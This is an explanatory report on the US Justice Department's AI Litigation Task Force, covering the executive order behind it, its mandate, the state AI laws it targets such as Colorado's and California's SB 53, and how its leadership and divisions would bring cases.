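# The Justice Department's AI Litigation Task Force: its leadership, mandate and choice of state laws to challenge

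## What is the AI Litigation Task Force, and why was it created?

The AI Litigation Task Force is a body in the United States Department of Justice whose only job is to challenge state laws on artificial intelligence (AI) that conflict with federal policy. Attorney General Pam Bondi created it on January 9, 2026, on President Donald Trump's instructions. The task force cannot strike down a law itself and must persuade a court to do so.

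On December 11, 2025, Trump told Bondi to set up the task force within 30 days. He did so in Executive Order 14365 (the order), published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). An executive order is a written command from the president to the federal agencies. It binds officials who answer to him, such as the attorney general, but not state legislatures. Bondi announced the task force on January 9, a day before the deadline, in a one-page memo to the department's employees, the Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026) (the January memo).

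### Why the states legislated first

Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* (2025) noted that the country had no federal standard for AI when Trump signed the order, and that states had filled the gap. Companies were already using AI to help decide who gets a job interview, an apartment lease, a home loan or certain medical care. Researchers had found that these systems make mistakes, sometimes by favoring one race or gender, according to ClickOrlando's *Trump signs executive order to block state AI regulations* (2025).

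Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 159 AI laws from 46 states in 2025 alone. Other counts for that year range from about 100 to 136, depending on what is treated as an AI law. Many of these laws are narrow, such as bans on deepfakes in elections or rules for the government's own use of AI. At the time of the order, only four states (Colorado, California, Utah and Texas) had laws that set some rules for AI across the whole private sector, according to a privacy professionals' association cited by ClickOrlando.

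The more demanding state laws include examples from Colorado, Illinois, and California. Colorado's 2024 statute, which never took effect in its original form, would have required companies to guard against "algorithmic discrimination" when building or using AI for decisions in areas such as jobs and housing. Illinois bars employers who use predictive software from discriminating against applicants, including indirectly through their zip codes. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, covers certain developers of the most advanced, or "frontier," models. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025), a developer must publish its safety framework, post a report before releasing a new frontier model to others, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's emergency services office, and report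 critical safety incidents.

California's attorney general enforces SB 53 through civil penalties, as Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) explains. That office is separate from Bondi's. The federal attorney general, whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent, heads the Justice Department and represents the United States in court. Each state has its own attorney general, elected by voters in most states, who enforces the state's laws, usually defends them against lawsuits, and does not take orders from the federal attorney general. When the task force challenges a state AI law, the opposing lawyers will generally work for a state attorney general.

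### The "patchwork" argument

In the order, Trump complained mainly that state-by-state lawmaking creates "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" that makes compliance harder, especially for start-ups. He also said that some states push companies to build "ideological bias" into their models, citing Colorado's law as an example, and that some state laws apply beyond the state's borders.

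The case for uniform rules is strongest for small companies. A product on the internet has users in every state from its first day, and working out what each state requires costs a company of ten people about as much as one of ten thousand. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), from the start-up advocacy group Engine, says a company with users in a dozen states can face a dozen sets of obligations. Its best example is chatbots, where a small firm with one product may have to satisfy three different state laws. In 2026 Washington required companion chatbots to identify themselves as non-human and to respond to users who express thoughts of self-harm. Oregon gave individuals the right to sue. Tennessee, by Engine's account, made it a felony to knowingly train AI to do things like provide emotional support.

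Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made a similar argument to a House subcommittee in May 2025. He testified that contradictory regulation would end up "decimating little tech innovators" and that a pause on state laws would give them breathing space.

The administration's other argument is about China. "It is pass/fail versus China," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters at the signing. Trump said investment would dry up if companies "had to get 50 different approvals from 50 different states". That misdescribes the state laws. SB 53's four duties are to publish and to report, and none requires California's permission to release anything. The China argument was also hard to reconcile with Trump's recent decision to let the chipmaker Nvidia sell its second-most advanced AI chips there. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, quoted in Michigan Public's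 *Trump is trying to preempt state AI laws via an executive order* (2025), warned that the sales could dilute America's most significant advantage in the race, depending on the quantity.

Some of the sharpest criticism of the patchwork claim has come from conservatives. In *Patchwork or Consensus?*, a memo for the Institute for Family Studies, Hayden (2026) reviewed 276 AI-related laws that states enacted between 2023 and 2025. Only 33 (12 percent), from 12 states, contained rules specific to companies that develop or deploy AI. Many of the rest were budget items, research programs or criminal bans. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, had spoken of fifty states going in fifty directions and cited 1,200 bills. Hayden responds that most bills die (136 of 1,136 passed in 2025) and that those that pass tend to share the same concerns. He objects to preemption so broad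 that it would remove protections for children and consumers, but he does not oppose a federal standard.

Hayden's figures deflate the number 50, but they do not settle how heavy the burden is. His count stops at the end of 2025, and Brennen found 14 new companion-chatbot laws in the first half of 2026, eight of them in states under full Republican control. Nor does a tally of laws measure their reach. The California Attorney General (2025) told congressional leaders that 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies have their home in the state, so a single statute there touches most of the industry. (The point of that letter was that state rules and innovation can coexist.)

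State rules for the largest AI developers have been converging. New York amended its frontier-model law to align closely with California's, and Illinois legislators passed a similar bill that adds outside audits. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill and described the process as a kind of reverse federalism, in which a few big states set a standard for everyone. The patchwork of state laws seems to affect smaller companies, whose products fall under many narrow, differing laws, more than the few firms that build frontier models.

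### Two failures in Congress

Before Trump turned to litigation, his allies tried to block state AI laws through Congress. On May 22, 2025, the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. House Republicans had put the clause in a section on modernizing federal computer systems, as Hendrix and Lima-Strong reported in *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws* (2025). The bill also covered taxes, immigration and the rest of Trump's domestic program, so the vote is weak evidence of how many members wanted the moratorium.

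In the Senate, the clause ran into the Byrd Rule, which bars provisions that are mainly not about the budget from this kind of bill. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, recast the ban as a condition: states would have to observe a "temporary pause" to remain eligible for additional federal broadband money. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* reports that Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who feared for state laws on child safety and privacy, got Cruz to agree to five years with some exemptions. The deal then collapsed during an all-night voting session, and Blackburn joined Democrats in an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 on July 1, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting against it.

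Opponents of preemption often cite the 99-1 vote, but it is a little misleading because the 99 include Cruz himself, who had already lost when he voted against the measure. Opposition outside the Senate is better evidence of how unpopular the idea was. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general had come out against it, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

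Supporters tried again in the autumn with the annual defense bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. On November 25 the attorneys general of 32 states, the District of Columbia and three territories wrote to congressional leaders to object. Those of Idaho, Louisiana and Mississippi signed alongside those of California and New York. They argued that broad preemption would keep states from responding quickly to new dangers such as AI-driven scams and harmful conversations with children, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban*. On December 2 House Majority Leader Steve Scalise conceded that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for the provision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

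Trump signed the order nine days later. Bloomberg Government described it as the culmination of months of lobbying by AI companies, led by OpenAI and Google, and by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In the order, Trump still called on Congress to set a national standard and told his advisers to draft one. Until such a standard exists, he wrote, his administration must "check the most onerous and excessive laws emerging from the States". The task force handles the litigation in that interim plan. Other parts of the plan use federal funding and agency rules to put pressure on states.

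### How a lawsuit can stop a state law

The plan relies on courts because the order has no direct effect on state law. The law firm BakerHostetler writes in *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* that state statutes remain fully enforceable unless a court invalidates them or Congress overrides them.

Preemption is the rule that valid federal law overrides state law that conflicts with it or enters a field that federal law occupies. It comes from the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law "the supreme law of the land". The task force must base its challenges on an existing federal statute or regulation, or on the Constitution itself, including its provisions on trade between the states, because a president's stated wish for fewer state rules is not by itself such a law.

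The Justice Department can challenge a state law by filing its own lawsuit, with the United States as plaintiff. It can also intervene in someone else's lawsuit, as it did against Colorado's law. An intervenor joins the case as a party with its own claims, and can file motions, present evidence and appeal. The department can also file a statement of interest, which gives the federal government's views in a case to which it is not a party. The judge may find the statement persuasive or ignore it, and the department gains no control over the case.

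Lawsuits can take years, so challengers often begin by seeking a preliminary injunction, a court order that blocks enforcement of a law while the case proceeds. To get one, a challenger normally has to show that it will probably win and that, without the order, it would suffer harm that a later victory could not repair. The judge also weighs the hardship to each side and the public interest. The injunction does not finally decide whether the law is valid, but it may matter more than the eventual judgment to a company facing a compliance deadline.

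### Objections from both parties

Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, objected on constitutional grounds. "An executive order doesn't/can't preempt state legislative action," he wrote three days before the signing, adding that Congress could in theory do so. The order does not claim to preempt state laws by itself, but sends lawyers to argue that they are preempted. Still, DeSantis had identified the plan's weakness, since Congress had declined to pass a preemption statute that would have made those lawyers' work easy.

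Other Republicans objected to the substance of the order. Governor Spencer Cox of Utah said he would have preferred an order that left state laws alone, because states must help protect children and families. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, once Trump's press secretary, had led the Republican governors' letter against the summer moratorium. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies complained that a populist movement was cutting the people out of "the most critical issue of our day".

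Democrats were blunter. E&E News' *Trump goes to war with states over AI* reported that Newsom called the order a "con job". In November, New York Governor Kathy Hochul had said of a leaked draft that the White House was trying to shield big corporations from basic precautions. Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026) reported that six days after the signing, Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts introduced the States' Right to Regulate AI Act, which would bar federal spending to carry out the order.

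Sacks tried to calm the critics by saying the administration would target only "the most onerous examples of state regulations" and would leave child-safety laws alone. Adam Billen of Encode, a nonprofit that works on child safety and AI, thought the order would still do damage. He said states would hold back for fear of a federal attack, even if courts threw out everything in the order.

By Brennen's figures, states had enacted 109 AI laws by July 1, 2026, down from 121 by the same date a year earlier. The number of states enacting them fell more sharply, from 39 to 29. These declines fit Billen's prediction, but ten of the states without a new law were still in session, and Brennen found no clear pattern by party or by the amount of broadband money at stake. He also saw lawmakers moving toward child safety and data centers, subjects that Trump, in the order, said a federal law should leave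 to the states. Some of that shift would probably have happened without the order.

Congress has continued to debate a federal law. The White House published its outline for one in March 2026. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A year earlier, Trahan had attacked the ten-year moratorium as a gift to "Big Tech CEOs". News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) reported that by late September, the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing before the November elections was about electricity costs.

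## What does its mandate allow, and what does it leave out?

The task force's mandate comes from section 3 of Trump's order, which is two sentences long in the Federal Register, and from the one-page Justice Department memo in which Bondi set up the task force in January. Bondi repeated most of section 3 and quoted long stretches of it, so her omissions are easy to spot.

### The order and the memo, phrase by phrase

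| Subject | Section 3 of the order | January memo |
|---|---|---|
| The job | "sole responsibility shall be to challenge State AI laws" | Same words |
| Which laws | Those "inconsistent with the policy set forth in section 2" | Those "inconsistent with the policy", after a quotation of section 2 |
| Opening of the list of legal grounds | "including on grounds that" | "on grounds that" |
| Trade between states | Laws that "unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce" | Same words |
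| Federal rules | Laws "preempted by existing Federal regulations" | Same words |
| Everything else | Laws "otherwise unlawful in the Attorney General's judgment" | Laws "otherwise unlawful" |
| Commerce Department's findings | "including, if appropriate, those laws identified pursuant to section 4" | No equivalent |
| White House advisers | A duty to consult four of them "from time to time" | Same words |
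| Members | No equivalent | A chair, a vice chair and a list of offices |

The words "sole responsibility" limit the task force but not the rest of the department. The task force's mandate does not cover suing AI companies, for example, or defending the federal government's own AI systems. Other Justice Department lawyers can still do both. They can also challenge a state law without involving the task force, because section 9 of the order preserves the department's existing powers.

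Under the policy, a single sentence in section 2, the United States is to "sustain and enhance" its global dominance in AI "through a minimally burdensome national policy framework". Almost any state rule that costs an AI company money could count as inconsistent with that. The wording is a little odd, since Congress had enacted no such framework for a state law to be inconsistent with.

In section 1 of the executive order, Trump spoke of checking the "most onerous and excessive" state laws, and Sacks promised critics the same. Section 3 does not limit challenges to such laws. Bondi's memo also omits the phrase, along with Trump's statement that he was acting only until a national standard exists.

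Bondi's other cuts matter less than they might seem to. Trump's list of legal grounds begins with "including", so its entries are examples, while Bondi's list looks complete. But both lists end with laws that are "otherwise unlawful", which covers every ground on which a court could act. That includes preemption by a federal statute, since the preemption ground in both texts names only regulations.

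Bondi also left out the phrase "in the Attorney General's judgment". That phrase let the attorney general choose the legal theories, which the office already allows, and it could not have bound a judge. She may simply have ended the quotation at a convenient point.

The task force's mandate doesn't mention the Commerce Department, although Trump's order called for the task force to challenge, where appropriate, laws that Commerce identifies in its evaluation of state AI laws. Neither the order nor the mandate requires the Justice Department to wait for Commerce before suing, though the law firm Baker Botts wrote that Commerce "must first identify and refer a state law." Waiting would have delayed any lawsuits, because the Justice Department was the only agency to meet the order's March 11 deadline, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group.

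Bondi wrote in the memo that the task force "shall challenge" inconsistent state laws on the listed grounds. That wording is stricter than anything in the order and, taken literally, would oblige the task force to challenge every such law. Nobody outside the government can enforce it, so a company that wants a state law challenged can only ask the department to act. Trump wrote in section 9 that the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States, and an internal memo gives outsiders no better claim.

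### A target is not the same as an illegal law

The mandate contains two tests. The administration decides whether a state law is inconsistent with federal policy, which makes the law a target, but a court can strike it down only if a judge finds it unlawful.

The policy test carries no weight in court. *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton*, a Harvard Law Review blog essay, says that authority to litigate is no substitute for authority to make law. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (2025) points out that the order did not add to the department's legal powers.

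A law can fail the policy test and still be lawful. Suppose a state requires every company that sells AI bookkeeping software there to have an outsider test it once a year, and to keep the results on file. Complying costs money, and no other state has a similar rule, so the law is hard to reconcile with a "minimally burdensome" national framework. The task force could challenge it in court.

Suppose a state requires companies that sell software there to test it for errors in people's accounts and keep the results on file. The rule treats local and out-of-state sellers alike, covers only sales within the state, and costs little compared with the benefit of catching those errors. No federal statute or regulation deals with such testing, and the state doesn't force anyone to publish the results. The Justice Department's lawyers would be objecting to the policy without a legal ground for challenging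 it, so they should lose.

A state law could also be unlawful but consistent with the administration's policy, and the task force has no instruction to challenge such a law.

Commentators disagree about how many state laws fail both tests. In *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, Bullock (2025) expected the task force to find "slim pickings" until federal agencies adopt new AI regulations. He reasoned that companies could already sue over any costly state law that federal rules plausibly preempt, and he knew of no such suit against the best-known laws. The Brennan Center was also reassured that the industry had held back from suing.

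That evidence was weak in December 2025, because companies had little reason to sue yet. SB 53 did not take effect until January 1, 2026, and Colorado's law was not yet in force. A private suit against Colorado's law followed, and the department joined it. Bullock's point about federal regulations is stronger, because a state law cannot conflict with a regulation that does not exist.

### Limits on its powers

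The task force's only power is to "challenge" state laws, which can mean filing a lawsuit, intervening in one or submitting a statement of interest. The department has since made court filings on Colorado's and Minnesota's laws. A state law stays in force after the department files a complaint, so companies that stop complying in response do so at their own risk.

The task force also cannot write the federal rules that would make its cases easier. Trump gave that work to other agencies. He told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard for AI models, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to issue a policy statement on state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs". The task force could rely on a valid federal regulation once an agency had adopted it. A policy statement would help less. Farmer noted in *Executive Order On AI Policy Sets Up Likely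 Litigations* (2026) that such a statement is not a binding rule and cannot preempt a state law.

The AI Litigation Task Force's mandate also does not cover prosecuting companies, even when they use AI to break federal law. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) describes a separate task force that coordinates the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI.

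A challenge can still hurt a state before any judge has ruled, however weak the case. In section 5 Trump told federal agencies to work out whether they could attach a condition to their discretionary grants. The condition would require a state whose AI law the task force has challenged to promise not to enforce that law while receiving the money. By Bullock's figures, discretionary grants make up more than a quarter of the roughly $1 trillion a year that the federal government gives to state and local governments. He expected that agencies could not attach the condition to most of these grants, because Congress never anticipated using them this way, but a cautious governor may not want to risk the money to find out.

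### Does a consumer lawsuit count as a "State AI law"?

Neither Trump nor Bondi defined "State AI law". A statute written specifically about AI, such as Colorado's, qualifies on any reading. Farmer found it unclear whether more general laws that affect AI also count, such as California's regulations on automated decisions, which come under a general consumer privacy statute. The law firm ZwillGen included a New York City law on bias audits, which is not a state law, among the order's likely targets.

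A harder case arose on October 14, 2026, when the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Zweifel-Keegan writes in *A view from DC* that they accuse the company of marketing ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing and letting harms to minors spread. They rely mainly on state laws against unfair and deceptive trade practices. Arkansas added older claims such as negligence and public nuisance, and Montana relied partly on its privacy statute.

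On the wording alone, these suits fall outside the mandate, because a lawsuit is not a law and a ban on deceptive marketing applies to other businesses as well as to AI companies such as OpenAI. In section 5, Trump wrote of states "enacting an AI law", which suggests he had legislation in mind.

Besides penalties, the eight states suing OpenAI want court orders that could halt advanced AI testing until the company meets specific safeguards. Some of the demands would restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can demonstrate their alignment with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Such an order from a state judge in Iowa would burden OpenAI far more than the reports SB 53 requires. Its effects could hardly be confined to Iowa, since OpenAI does not train a separate model for the state.

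The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an outline for Congress released in March, proposed to let states go on enforcing "laws of general applicability" against AI developers, including laws that prevent fraud and protect consumers. But it also proposed to bar states from regulating AI development, which it called "an inherently interstate phenomenon". The eight attorneys general are using generally applicable laws to seek a result that the White House would forbid. The outline does not bind the task force, but it is a good guide to what the administration wants.

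If the task force opposed these suits, it would probably do better to attack the remedies than the underlying statutes, because federal and state consumer-protection law have long operated in parallel, as the law firm O'Melveny observed. On the day the eight states sued, the FTC reportedly sent OpenAI and Anthropic its own demands for documents on security incidents and safeguards. Opposing the suits would also be politically awkward, because seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans.

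Other states have done the same. Florida had sued in June. In November the Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (2026) announced a legal action for $2.035 billion, and Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reported that California had sued over deceptive safety claims and risks to the public. Repealing every AI statute in the country would not end these cases, at least where they rest on general law.

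### Do the order's exemptions protect any state laws?

In section 8 Trump told two of his advisers to draft a federal statute that would preempt state AI laws. He also listed subjects on which the draft must not propose preempting "otherwise lawful" state laws:

- child safety protections;
- computing and data-center infrastructure for AI, apart from generally applicable permitting reforms;
- a state government's own purchase and use of AI;
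- other topics, which Trump left for later.

These exemptions do not bind the task force, because Trump attached them to "the legislative recommendation" and put nothing like them in section 3. Bullock read the text the same way and concluded that the task force might still sue over a child-safety law. He also found that a draft leaked in November 2025 did not mention child safety, so the exemption was added between that draft and the signing, but only to the legislative recommendation.

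Copying the list into section 3 would have changed little, because the list covers only "otherwise lawful" state laws, and the task force goes to court to argue that a law is unlawful.

Commentators have sometimes missed this. Loyola University Chicago's *Trump’s Executive Order Signals Federal Disruption for New State AI Laws* describes the order as preserving these categories of state regulation and therefore limiting federal interference. ZwillGen was more careful, calling child-protection laws "unlikely to be targets". That prediction about officials' behavior is reasonable, given Sacks's assurances and the popularity of such laws in both parties. Still, Bullock warned that the category is broad and poorly defined, and that states could recast many of the laws the White House most dislikes as child-safety measures. A policy of sparing all child-safety laws might therefore protect more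 laws than the administration wants.

The White House seems to have narrowed some of the section 8 exemptions in its March outline. Section 8 exempts state AI laws on child safety, whereas the outline protects "generally applicable" laws, such as bans on child sexual abuse material, even when AI generates the material. The data-center exemption shrank to zoning laws and the placement of AI infrastructure, while the exemption for a state's own use of AI remained. A state could defend its new companion-chatbot law as a child-safety measure under section 8, but it would struggle to call that law generally applicable under the outline.

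## Who leads it, and which parts of the Justice Department staff it?

Under Bondi's January memo, the attorney general or a designee chairs the task force, and the associate attorney general, the department's third-ranking official, is vice chair. The memo also provides for representatives from the Civil Division and from the offices of the deputy attorney general, the associate attorney general and the solicitor general.

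Todd Blanche has run the department since Trump removed Bondi in April 2026, at first as acting attorney general. Stanley Woodward became associate attorney general three months before Bondi created the task force and still held the post in November 2026.

### From Bondi to Blanche

Bondi led the task force for less than three months. On April 2, 2026, Trump wrote on Truth Social that she was leaving for "a much needed and important new job in the private sector". Blanche, her deputy, would take over as acting attorney general. Bondi was due to leave the department altogether 45 days later, according to Axios' *Attorney General Pam Bondi pushed out* (2026).

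None of the reported reasons for her removal involved AI. Trump had demanded prosecutions of his adversaries and was frustrated at her lack of progress, according to the ABA Journal (2026). Her handling of the files on Jeffrey Epstein, the late sex offender, had also angered both parties. Michigan Public (2026) gave a similar account. Blanche said that only Trump knew the reason, according to the Associated Press article *Only Trump knows why he replaced Bondi as attorney general* (2026).

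Blanche was Trump's criminal defense lawyer before he joined the department in 2025. The Senate narrowly confirmed him as attorney general on August 8, 2026. Richer (2026) reported in *Blanche seeks to rally a depleted Justice Department workforce in first speech* that two Republicans voted against him because they thought the department had become politicized under Trump.

The change of Attorney General did not require a new memo, because Bondi wrote the January memo as "the Attorney General" and the role of chair most naturally goes with the office. Blanche already knew the subject, since as deputy he ran one of the four offices that Bondi had named. The department moved against Colorado's law on April 24, three weeks after he took over. It filed its views on Minnesota's law in August, within two weeks of his confirmation.

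It is less clear whether Blanche chairs the task force in person. MLex's *Bondi stands up AI Litigation Task Force at US DOJ* (2026) reported on the day of the memo that Bondi would be the chair, but her words were "I or my designee". Neither she nor Blanche has publicly named a designee. The Department of Justice's *Select Publications*, a web page of the attorney general's memos, orders and letters, as updated on August 2, 2026, lists the January memo but no title that refers to a designee. This is only weak evidence that there is no designee, because the page is a selection and an attorney general can delegate the job without publishing anything. The attorney general is also responsible for the FBI, the federal prisons and every federal prosecutor, so somebody else probably does most of the chair's work.

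### The vice chair, Stanley Woodward

Woodward is the most likely person to be doing it. The Senate confirmed him in October 2025, according to his Federalist Society biography. He came from the White House, where he was a senior counselor to Trump, and before that he was a trial lawyer and co-founder of the firm Brand Woodward, according to the Department of Justice's *President Donald J. Trump Intends to Nominate Individuals to Key Posts*. He represented one of Trump's co-defendants in the criminal case over classified documents. Klasfeld (2026) wrote in *Saturday Rewind* that Trump's political action committees paid the firm an estimated $1.4 million to represent his allies.

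The offices Woodward supervises matter more to the task force than his background. The Department of Justice's *Office of the Associate Attorney General* lists a dozen, including the Civil Division, the Civil Rights Division, the Antitrust Division and the Environment and Natural Resources Division. Almost any noncriminal lawsuit against a state would come from one of those four divisions, so Woodward can get their lawyers to work together on a state AI law whether or not anyone calls it task force work.

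Woodward also seems to have taken a personal part in at least one AI case. In August 2026 the department filed a statement of interest supporting xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in its lawsuit against Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools, which use AI to create fake nude images of real people. Klasfeld reported that the department sent Woodward to submit the brief. Lawyers several ranks below him usually handle trial court filings, so his involvement suggests that the department's leaders cared about the case. It is the most direct public link between a task force officer and a filing on a state AI law, but it does not prove that he was acting as vice chair, because he would have supervised the Civil Division's work on such a brief anyway.

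CBS News' *You can't put a company in jail* (2026) reported that Woodward had made an unusual role for himself, repeatedly intervening in pending criminal cases against corporations. In October he told Antitrust Division lawyers to come to him if they ever had a problem with a judge.

### How a case would move through the four offices

Neither Trump nor Bondi said how a proposed lawsuit should move between the task force's offices, but each office's ordinary duties suggest a route. Suppose the department wanted to challenge the imaginary state law described earlier, which requires companies selling AI bookkeeping software to have an outsider test it once a year.

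**The Civil Division** would probably do most of the task force's work. It represents the United States in most noncriminal cases and spends much of its time defending federal agencies against lawsuits. Its lawyers would study the bookkeeping law, look for a federal statute, regulation or constitutional provision that it might violate, and write a memo recommending for or against a suit. They would also have to explain how the law injures the United States rather than the companies that sell the software, because a federal court will hear only a plaintiff with its own stake in the case.

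The memo would go to the head of the division, Brett Shumate. According to the Department of Justice's *Brett A. Shumate* (2025), he took the post on June 11, 2025, after some years as a partner at the law firm Jones Day. He knows this kind of case well because from 2017 to 2019 he supervised the Federal Programs Branch, then the part of the division that sued states over conflicts with federal law.

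**The associate attorney general's office** would review the recommendation next, since Shumate reports to Woodward. Its staff can see whether another division has an interest. For example, if the bookkeeping law also required companies to check for racial bias, the staff could bring in the Civil Rights Division.

**The deputy attorney general's office** is between Woodward and Blanche in the chain of command. The deputy is the department's second-ranking official and in effect its chief operating officer. According to a 2012 department manual, 25 components and 93 US attorneys (the chief federal prosecutors for each district) reported directly to the deputy, and another 13 components reported through the associate attorney general. The deputy's staff could weigh the bookkeeping case against everything else the department wants from that state, such as help with a criminal investigation.

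The deputy attorney general could probably approve the suit alone. Under a 2006 Justice Department manual, the deputy could use all of the attorney general's powers except those that the law reserves to the attorney general personally or that someone else holds exclusively. But suing a state over its AI law is politically important enough that Blanche would likely want to make the decision himself.

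The Civil Division would then file a complaint in a federal trial court and ask for a preliminary injunction. If a software company had already sued, the department could instead intervene in that case or submit a statement of interest.

**The solicitor general's office**, which represents the government in the Supreme Court, has little formal power at this point. Under the Justice Department's manual for its lawyers, the solicitor general decides whether the government will intervene in a trial court only when the case concerns the constitutionality of an act of Congress. A challenge to a state law does not normally raise that issue. But the office would have reason to read the complaint early, because an argument that works against a bookkeeping law in a trial court may be one the government would not want to defend before the Supreme Court.

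If the judge refuses the injunction, the solicitor general becomes much more important, because that office decides whether the department appeals. The department can appeal without waiting for the case to end, and it has 60 days instead of the usual 30 because the United States is a party. If the solicitor general decided against an appeal, the attempt to block the law early would end unless the attorney general overruled the decision. The trial lawyers would then have to carry on in the lower court while companies paid for their tests.

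If the solicitor general agreed to an appeal, the Civil Division's Appellate Staff would usually write the briefs and argue the case. The Department of Justice's *Civil Division Leadership* lists Eric McArthur as in charge of that staff. If the department lost again, the solicitor general would decide whether to ask the full appeals court to rehear the case.

The rules are different when the department has supported a company without becoming a party to the case. In the trial court, it can file a statement of interest without the solicitor general's permission. On appeal, the equivalent is an amicus brief, a filing by someone who is not a party, and the solicitor general has to approve it. The solicitor general also decides whether the government will intervene at that stage. The department could therefore support the bookkeeping company in the trial court, only for the solicitor general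 to refuse permission to support it on appeal.

In the Supreme Court, the solicitor general conducts the case or assigns and supervises whoever does. That covers the petition asking the justices to take the case, the briefs and the oral argument. Any settlement at that stage also needs the solicitor general's approval.

The four offices would have had a say in a major lawsuit against a state even without Bondi's January 2026 memo. The task force gives them a group devoted solely to state AI laws, where they can discuss a case before any one office commits to a position. That could save weeks when a compliance deadline is close. It also brings in the solicitor general's staff at the start, when they can still change the legal theory. The department has not said whether the group has met, or how often.

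### The branch that sues states

The Enforcement and Affirmative Litigation Branch is the obvious part of the Civil Division to handle the task force's cases. "Affirmative" litigation means lawsuits that the government starts rather than defends. The Department of Justice (2025) announced the branch in September 2025, more than two months before Trump signed the order, and divided it into two sections.

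The Enforcement Section brings cases against companies under consumer-protection statutes, including the Federal Trade Commission Act and the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act. The department named the largest technology companies among the section's possible targets. The Affirmative Litigation Section sues states, cities and private organizations that "interfere with or obstruct federal policies", a description close to the task force's own mandate.

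Jordan Campbell heads the branch as a deputy assistant attorney general, according to the division's leadership page, which puts him one level below Shumate.

Before the reorganization, three offices shared this work. Schwei, Henthorne and colleagues (2025) explained in *DOJ's New Affirmative Litigation Branch* that the Consumer Protection Branch brought consumer cases, while the Federal Programs Branch could sue over state policies that interfered with federal functions. The Office of Immigration Litigation could challenge state and local policies that interfered with immigration enforcement. But such suits were only a small part of the Federal Programs Branch's work, and the immigration office seldom brought them. Many of the lawyers also had to defend federal agencies, and they could not set aside deadlines in those cases to sue a state.

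The new branch has lawyers who work only on affirmative litigation. Schwei and colleagues expected them to bring more preemption lawsuits and file more statements of interest in the lower courts, where the department had traditionally assigned nobody to watch for suitable private cases. They advised companies to consider asking the branch for help. They were lawyers at Jenner & Block, a firm that Trump had targeted with an executive order and that had reason to be wary of the department, but their predictions have held up well for AI. In both Colorado and Minnesota, xAI sued first and the department then took its side.

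The division's cases in other fields give some idea of how an AI case could go. In 2025 it sued Texas over a law that let undocumented immigrants pay in-state tuition at public universities, and the two sides settled within hours. A state government that dislikes its own AI law could settle just as quickly, leaving nobody to defend the law unless a judge let someone else step in. The division also sued every active federal judge in Maryland over a standing order in immigration cases, but a judge dismissed that suit, calling it "novel and potentially calamitous litigation".

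No public source ties the branch to the task force. Bondi named only the Civil Division as a whole. When the department announced the branch, it listed misleading claims about gender transition and local policies that hinder immigration enforcement as priorities, and did not mention AI. The announcement on Colorado, the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Intervenes in xAI lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026), named neither the branch nor the task force.

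The connection is therefore a fairly strong inference from what the branch does. The division moved its lawsuits against states into this branch only months before Bondi asked it for representatives, so it would be odd to give AI cases to other lawyers. The link between the task force and the Colorado case is also an inference. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* noted that the department did not mention the task force when it announced the intervention, though the firm thought the move could well have resulted from Trump's directive.

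### Can other parts of the department join?

Bondi's list of members ends with "any other components or representatives" that the attorney general may designate "from time to time". A component is one of the department's offices or divisions. The attorney general can therefore add a whole division or a single lawyer, for one case or permanently, without approval from the White House or Congress.

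The Civil Rights Division is the obvious candidate for a component added to the task force. Bondi did not name it in the memo, but its head, Harmeet Dhillon, spoke alongside Shumate for the department when it joined the Colorado case. Either an attorney general had added the division by then, or the division worked on the case without belonging to the task force. The department's list of publications has no title about added components, but this is weak evidence, for the same reason that it is weak evidence about a designee. Membership would not have changed the court case, since divisions outside the task force can also challenge state AI laws.

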